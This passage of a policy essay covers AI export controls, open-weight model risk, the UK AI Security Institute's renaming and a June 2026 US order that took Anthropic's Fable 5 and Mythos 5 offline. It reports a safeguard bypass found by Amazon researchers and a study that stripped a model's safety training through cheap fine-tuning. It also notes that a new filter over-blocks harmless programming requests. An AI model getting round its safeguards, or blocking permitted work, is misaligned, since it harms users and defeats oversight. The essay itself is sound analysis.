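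Feith treats the smuggling as a sign that the controls are working, which is plausible, since people rarely smuggle things they can easily do without. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that their companies are short of chips. But if a third of China's computing power got past the controls, the controls are also failing on a large scale. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Chinese developers could "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as quoted in The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The controls may therefore slow China's AI development, but they have not stopped it from building advanced AI.

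Feith supports several specific proposals. One bill would extend export controls to renting chips remotely, and another would make chipmakers add features that detect diversion. A third would identify foreign companies that distil American models and share the information with the developers. The argument justifies these measures if governments apply them to adversaries and their suppliers, but it does not justify limiting which chips a hospital in Brazil may rent, and it has little to do with small open models. Keeping weights secret does not prevent distillation, which uses only a model's answers. To prevent it, a developer has to check who its customers are and watch for unusual patterns of use.

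Feith's case also combines security with commerce. Its stated aim is to preserve America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages", and one of its reasons for withholding chips is that Chinese firms would otherwise sell more AI infrastructure to other countries. That would hurt American companies whether or not it endangered anyone. Distillation can also cause commercial harm without creating a danger. If a Chinese company copies a model's ability to write advertisements, the American developer has a commercial grievance. The copying becomes a security matter when the ability is dangerous, such as skill at breaking into networks.

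### Dependence and the Huawei precedent

A country can also put itself at risk by relying on a rival's technology, even if nobody has attacked it yet. American politicians usually cite Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that their products threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

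The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used this history in a November report to warn against Chinese open models, which American companies are adopting for much the same reasons. A model could in one respect be harder to remove than a radio on a phone mast, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. The licence terms may also get worse once people depend on the model, and some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

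However, one important concern about Huawei applies only partly to DeepSeek. According to CyberScoop, Chinese laws require Huawei and ZTE to hand over user data when the government asks. That concern applies to DeepSeek's own online service, but much less to a copy of its weights on an American company's servers. The House investigators accepted that a company greatly lowers the risk of its users' data going straight to China by hosting the model in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese developer also cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

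Companies still depend on Chinese developers for future versions, and switching to another model takes work. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. That is a reason for companies to record which models their products contain and to have an alternative ready wherever a failure would be dangerous, but a poor reason to ban Chinese models from ordinary commercial software. Protectionists could also borrow the dependence argument more easily than any other, because it is partly a complaint that a cheap foreign product is winning customers, and the obvious remedy is to support a domestic one.

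America's allies could make the same argument about American models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this exposure more a future danger than an immediate one, and recommend open-weight models as one of several ways to reduce it. Worry about dependence can therefore give a country that makes no advanced models a reason to use open weights, because no foreign government can withdraw a copy the country already holds.

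### Release in tiers

The CFG researchers accept the arguments from irreversibility and timing, but they don't conclude that all advanced models should be closed. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that access should depend on how much danger a model poses:

- Most models would stay open for anyone to download. Developers would not have to withdraw existing ones that a credible standard rates as low-risk.
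- If a model exceeded a defined risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to medical data, is one of the precedents. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use it without getting the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

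National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would release weights only with credible evidence that they had dealt with the risks, so the burden of proof would fall on them, as in Gupta and Reddie's proposal.

Tiers suit the irreversibility problem because a developer can widen access later but cannot narrow it after publishing the weights. They also depend on what a model can do rather than on its developer's nationality, so a translation model would stay in the open tier whether it came from Paris or Beijing. That makes the proposal easier to defend against a charge of over-securitisation than a rule based on country or computing power.

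The main gap is that CFG describes who should set the threshold but not where it should be, so a cautious regulator could put nearly every advanced model in the restricted tier. Vetting is also fragile, because if one approved researcher leaks the weights, the model is permanently open.

Developers in other countries are a further problem, as a 2025 case in the CFG report illustrates. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though these did not measure that risk. CFG wants national institutes to align their standards, and Özcan and colleagues expect this to take time. Until then, a strict tier in one country can delay the spread of a dangerous capability only while that country's developers are ahead.

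## The case that national security thinking weakens AI safety

Some writers argue that people who see AI mainly as a contest with China tend to excuse it from ordinary safety checks. They reject the assumption, mostly shared by critics and defenders of AI restrictions, that AI becomes safer when a government treats it more seriously as a security matter. Those critics and defenders disagree about how far the government should go.

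### What happened to the language of safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) base this argument on the history of engineering. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They mainly blame AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety", rather than security agencies, for taking over the language of safety. In their account, these groups borrowed established engineering terms, changed their meanings, and used the redefined terms to support military adoption of AI.

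No engineered system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave experts the job of estimating the risk and society the job of deciding, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much to tolerate. That decision sets a threshold above which someone must reduce the risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

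Engineers then turn the threshold into a requirement. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest, a protective system may fail 1–10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have confused these steps. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the target, although the target should be set first, by a public decision. Other frameworks contain claims about avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it usually means probing a model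 for harmful answers and then adjusting its safeguards.

National security is used to excuse weaker evidence. If the United States must adopt AI before China does, a lengthy safety assessment can seem dispensable. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that Starr's generation developed its thresholds during a nuclear arms race. Their main example of the newer approach is Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to determine how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. The task force looked at broad capabilities instead of applying established safety practice, and when it ended, a unit was created for "rapid user-centric experimentation". An aviation regulator, by contrast, certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. Khlaaf and Myers West also fear that civilians will inherit the weaker standards, because military practice can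 set precedents for systems such as power grids.

The paper gives better evidence that vocabulary has changed than that safety thresholds have fallen. It says nobody has agreed a threshold for AI, so the standards it describes as lowered come from other fields, such as nuclear power and defence. It also doesn't document a case in which a weak military standard spread to a civilian system. Its claim that dangerous capabilities are speculative is much less convincing since the AI-driven attacks on Korean financial firms in 2026.

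Its distinction between capability and safety has held up better. A test of what a model can do for an attacker is useful evidence about attacks, but it does not show that the model is reliable enough to help a doctor or a military commander. Gupta and Reddie's benchmarks and CFG's release tiers both depend on capability tests. Such tests can help a regulator decide who should have a model, but the model may still make dangerous mistakes when those people use it.

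### Racing as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how rivalry with China affects domestic law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained by developing AI faster does more for national security than oversight would. Governments that believe this put off regulating AI until they have won the race.

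The clearest evidence comes from companies' comments to the US government in March 2025 on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could hinder competitiveness and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, citing national security and innovation. Amazon said more generally that open markets and "technological dynamism" served the country's security.

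Anthropic's submission fits the pattern less well. The company asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

These documents show that companies used security arguments to seek relief from regulation. They do not show that the companies were insincere, since a firm facing different laws in fifty states has an ordinary reason to want a single national law. They also do not show that the lobbying worked. President Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January, before the companies wrote. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China, but the moratorium did not become law.

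Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes strategic sense only if three things are true:

1. A country that gets ahead stays ahead. Abiri doubts this because the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.
2. Regulation slows developers enough to matter. Abiri replies mostly with examples from other industries. After the US drug regulator got more resources and fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.
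3. Getting there first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of a hurried release. Abiri thinks rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, while the country that rushed has given up protections such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The second reply is the weakest. The drug figures show that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but they don't show that regulation causes no delay. Abiri reports that China's rules delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. This disproves the picture of China as an AI "wild west", but if leads last only months, a six-month delay could use one up. The third point depends on what a country does with its lead. Even a short lead is useful for repairing vulnerable software, which was the purpose of Mythos's limited first release.

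Abiri finds a narrower version of the same reasoning in Chinese policy. China's 2023 generative AI rules dropped a draft requirement to license every service in advance, but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain's experience can show what happens when a government replaces "safety" with "security". It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The original aim, as eWeek quotes it, was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

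On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a Paris summit. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets both decisions as a turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. The United States renamed its own safety institute that June.

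According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government also emphasised the institute's ties to defence and intelligence bodies. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

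The change in scope worried Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society. The Independent reported the objection in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and LBC quoted Birtwistle as saying it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the technology department was dealing with bias through other programmes. But in July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap that department and redistribute its functions, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Kyle's assurance therefore depends on the commitment of whoever takes over the work.

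Extreme risks stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle wrote in his letter that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about this danger (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times (2026), *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

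*Position* (2026) lists the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute among several signs that governments no longer put checks for catastrophic risk at the centre of their public message, though it accepts that each change had its own cause. The British example fits this claim poorly, because the institute dropped social harms from its remit and kept catastrophic risks.

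The UK AI Safety Institute was already using the testing methods that Khlaaf and Myers West dislike before it was renamed. They cite two documents for its reliance on capability evaluations, one of them from August 2024, six months before the change. Their employer, the AI Now Institute, objected to the new arrangements for a different reason. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using advanced AI in its own military and security services, where the models' vulnerabilities could endanger the country.

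### Looser rules at home and tighter access abroad

Rivalry with another country can lead a government to tighten rules on who may have a technology and loosen rules on what its makers must do to show that it is safe. Abiri describes American officials supporting export controls on chips while rejecting strict international limits on advanced models, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore them. The House voted to stop states from regulating AI a month after the government banned exports of the H20 chip.

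An export rule might stop a university in Kenya from getting chips for crop research, while an American hospital buys a diagnostic model whose maker never had to show how often it is wrong. The university could reasonably complain about too much security. Relaxing every AI rule would help it, but not the hospital's patients, who have reason to complain about too little safety. Anyone judging whether a country has over-securitised AI therefore has to examine its rules one at a time.

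Rivalry with China gives politicians an argument for combining looser AI rules at home with tighter ones abroad, but they don't always use it. The Biden administration restricted chip exports and also proposed precautions for AI at home. The Trump administration later allowed H200 sales to China, and in June 2026 it issued its own executive order on advanced AI.

### What security agencies can contribute

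Supporters of the security approach can reply that safety bodies cannot test for some dangers on their own. An evaluator needs chemical weapons specialists to judge whether a model would really help someone make such a weapon, and governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. The British institute works with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory on dual-use scientific capabilities and with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking.

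This work has produced usable evidence. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Security concerns also attract funding. The British government's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

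The AI Security Institute has limited formal authority, and its power is mostly influence. Ministers created it without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that if a company refuses to let it test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and its letter quickly became the basis of a policy announcement.

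The British government may gain stronger powers through cybersecurity law. In October 2026 it said it would consider strengthening a bill on essential services to cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how to identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). If Parliament agrees, concern about security will have led to more safety regulation in Britain, the opposite of what Abiri describes in Washington.

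However, security agencies test for the dangers they know about. A cyber centre has good reason to study hacking, but little reason to check whether a hospital's diagnostic model is accurate or a welfare system treats some applicants unfairly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the British renaming also gave people affected by AI less opportunity to challenge it, by removing civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. Security agencies are therefore well placed to test for cyberattacks and weapons, but health and welfare regulators need their own testers.

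## The June 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no quick way to tell them from American users, so it switched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later. The case is a good test of the over-securitisation charge because officials named a specific danger, which can be compared with what the order restricted.

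### A voluntary review, then a licence requirement

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that planned a voluntary review of advanced models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The order stated that nothing in the section creating the review authorised mandatory licensing of new models.

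Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, long before the 60 days were up. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners, who use it to defend computer systems. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

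Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to supply either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic's other models stayed online.

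In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 began to return the next day.

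Anthropic made concessions to reach this outcome. Lutnick wrote in his final letter that the company had agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, according to DW. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing.

Much of this resembles the review that the executive order had made voluntary. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure, S&P Global (2026) reported. The executive order doesn't forbid using those tools, because its disclaimer covers only the section that created the review. Commerce can still use whatever powers it has under older export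 law. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer now has to consider what Commerce might do if it refuses.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on one provision of a statute and one of the export regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The order's legal basis was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One way it can do this is by informing a company that it needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

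The power applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the same section, which FindLaw reproduces. The President leads that process together with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include a public comment period.

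Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one because, unlike licence applications, is-informed letters from BIS don't require approval from other departments. This does not settle whether the government had ever identified models like Fable as an emerging technology. If it had not, Commerce skipped the step at which the law requires officials to ask whether a control would work and what its drawbacks would be.

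Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using this power on anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as present in sanctions law but absent from the export regulations. However, section 4817 itself applies the protection to this power. This limit may matter, but it is unsettled whether a model that writes new text on request counts as informational material.

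The order was based on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. This section lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for specific transactions when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using such a ground to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The Harvard essay adds that the letter contained no explanation of which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

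A rule limited to listed countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore under a false name. Officials could cite this to defend the broader order, but the same officer could evade that too by posing as an American, because its wording did not restrict American users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the usual practice as much narrower, with a letter to a chip exporter naming particular customers.

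### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both grounds apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. People who use Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model. For 17 years BIS had told companies that similar arrangements generally fell outside its rules.

In its first opinion on renting out computing power over the internet, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the regulations did not cover this service, because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. Providers therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. There were exceptions, such as when a provider knew its service would directly assist someone developing chemical weapons.

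In January 2011, BIS issued a second opinion, which Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) summarises. Cloud companies had asked whether they needed deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled technology. BIS said they did not, because the cloud company was not the exporter. Nixon Peabody noted that this seemed at odds with the idea of a deemed export.

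The third opinion is the closest to Anthropic's situation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers foreign customers who sent data to software on an American server and received processed data back, without downloading the software. BIS found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

That reservation gives Commerce a possible legal argument. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested that a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack, and called the order's legal framework plausible on its face. Rozenshtein wrote this a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which drew on the published text,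 points out that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to produce. Even under Rozenshtein's theory, summarising a rental contract would not export anything dangerous.

Commerce could also argue that giving a foreign company access amounts to handing over the model, because the company can distil it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's source code, which programmers write and read, can be a deemed export, but giving them the object code, which a computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not be a deemed export just because someone could use them to distil the model. The comparison is sound as a reading of the rules, although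 distilling a model may be far more rewarding than reverse engineering a program. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer ever sends.

The order had a firmer legal basis where it covered Anthropic employees who handle the weights, because weights are much closer to the technology that the deemed export rules were written for. The abandoned AI diffusion framework of 2025 would also have controlled weights. But as Rozenshtein noted, controlling weights this way could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 only with the second letter.

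An agency may change its interpretation of its own rules, and BIS limited each opinion to the facts it was given. But all three opinions were still on its website when the letter went out, and the cloud industry had relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. On balance, the legal case for applying the order to ordinary users of Fable looks weak, while the case for applying it to people with access to the model's weights looks stronger.

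### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employs developers who work from Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's argument that Anthropic "took no independent action" and cut off access only because the government had threatened it with penalties.

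Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and said the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covers access to hosted models, and invoked the legal protection for informational materials.

No ruling in the case has been publicly reported. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that a judge has nothing left to vacate. American courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat its action, and Kessler's remark about the bureau's tools would support that argument. Without a judgment, Commerce's view that using a hosted model can count as an export remains untested.

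### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick's first letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. As Reuters reported it, the letter did not allege that anyone in China had already gained access.

Rozenshtein relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that after Amazon's warning, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said such work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

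Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. According to Anthropic, two weeks of further testing supported this. Three less capable models, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

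This claim is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If the tests are right, the reported bypass added almost none. Anthropic ran the tests and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

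Officials could still have had good reason to worry. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, only safeguards keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. A minor bypass may be a sign that someone will find a worse one. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, though nobody had reported one for Fable by 30 June.

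That worry is hard to reconcile with how the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls. The filter does little against unknown techniques, so if officials feared a universal bypass, that danger remained on 30 June. If they feared only the reported technique, they had required a worldwide licence over a finding that weaker models could match, according to Anthropic's evidence. The government's best reply is that Anthropic's promises of early access and faster reporting also reduced the wider risk.

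The two sides also had no common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly blames the government's use of emergency controls and private pressure on the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies. Kessler, by contrast, told the committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

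### The suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over the company's refusal to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in effect putting it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic was challenging that decision in court when the June letter arrived.

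Because of that history, some suspected that Commerce was punishing Anthropic, a suspicion Stimson found understandable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged it by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The order was also unusual for this administration. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* contrasts it with the administration's AI Action Plan, which promised to free AI companies from "bureaucratic red tape".

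Some evidence suggests that the order was not meant to punish Anthropic. Amazon, whose reported warning preceded the order, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from the company's punishment. Officials and Anthropic's technical staff met almost every day after the order. If the government did approve Fable's release beforehand, it could have obstructed the company more easily by withholding that approval.

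The government also asked one of Anthropic's main competitors, evidently OpenAI, to limit a release. On 26 June that company released its newest models only to a small group of partners, after telling officials who they were. Axios reported that OpenAI's model had gone through government reviews that the company called unsustainable. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company's models. The treatment was still unequal, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, after millions of people had started using Fable. The OpenAI release also came two weeks after that order, when the government already faced accusations of singling Anthropic out.

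None of this establishes a motive. Hegseth's remark shows that a senior official was pleased with the result, but not that he or anyone else sought it as revenge. Officials may have been sincerely alarmed by the bypass and also less patient with a company they disliked. Floyd's test, which compares what a government does with what it says about the threat, gives mixed results. Restricting foreigners is consistent with a fear of foreign intelligence services, but leaving comparable models alone is not. Better evidence would have to come from inside the government, such as messages officials exchanged before the letter went out. An ordinary protectionist motive seems unlikely, since the order hurt a leading American company and gave its foreign customers a reason to try a competitor.

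### Customers, defenders and allies

Whatever the motive, the order affected many people besides foreign spies. The government's evidence concerned one ability, finding and exploiting software flaws, but the licence requirement covered everything the two models could do. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Legion, for example, lost a tool for legal work because of a danger unrelated to legal work. In scope, the order went further than the published evidence supported.

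Anthropic cut off Americans, which the order did not require, partly because it could not check users' nationality. But BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not have to ask about nationality. A government that gives that advice and then imposes a nationality rule with immediate effect should expect a company to shut everyone out. Some of the disruption has also outlasted the order, as Anthropic says the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

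The order also cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, when they could have been using it to find and repair weaknesses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* went further and argued that the shutdown had not improved safety at all. That is too strong, because the shutdown led to the new filter and to closer government testing, but those gains must be weighed against the repairs that defenders could not make in the meantime.

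American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. The original order had made no exceptions for allies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task, and usually had no claim under their contracts. Their contingency plans covered a supplier's failure but not an order from the supplier's government to stop service.

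Woodward and Rogoyski compare the allies' position with their earlier dependence on American satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

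## How much danger open-weight models add

Anthropic's best argument against the June order was that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable. Advocates of open-weight models argue similarly that, because people have already downloaded many open models, a regulator needs to know how much danger a new one adds.

### Marginal risk as a subtraction

The marginal risk of an open model is the harm people do once they have it, minus the harm they would do with the tools already available. A regulator then sets this against the benefits:

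*net benefit of release = added benefits − (harm with the open model − harm with existing tools)*

Suppose, as an invented example, that online criminals do $100 million of damage a year in some country, and would do $108 million after a new open model came out. The marginal risk is the extra $8 million. If security teams could use the model to prevent $5 million of damage, and other people gained $6 million from it, releasing it would leave the country $3 million a year better off.

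Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a checklist in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under the checklist, researchers should name a specific threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and show what open models add. They should also ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. When the group applied the checklist to published studies of dangers such as phishing and biological weapons, most had skipped some steps. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the group traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same two features, easy customisation and weak monitoring.

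In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the President on telecoms policy, used the same approach in a report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, check it against warning signs, and act if the danger grew.

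Comparing each new open model with existing tools can understate the total added danger, because each release becomes one of the existing tools for judging the next. If ten successive releases each increase the harm by 3%, each increase looks minor, but together they increase it by about 34%. OpenAI's reason for releasing gpt-oss, that it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models, is open to this objection. A regulator can guard against the problem by also comparing each new model with the tools that existed on a fixed date.

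Existing tools also include closed models, and people disagree about how much protection their safeguards give. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples. They did it through OpenAI's own customisation service for less than 20 cents. If closed models' safeguards were still that easy to remove, opening the weights would add little danger. Tests on a Chinese model in September 2026 (described below) suggest that safeguards on some hosted models have since improved a good deal.

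The main change since the NTIA report is in what models can do. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had measured, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Regulators now have much of the evidence on hacking that NTIA lacked, but they can learn little from it about biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

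### The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3

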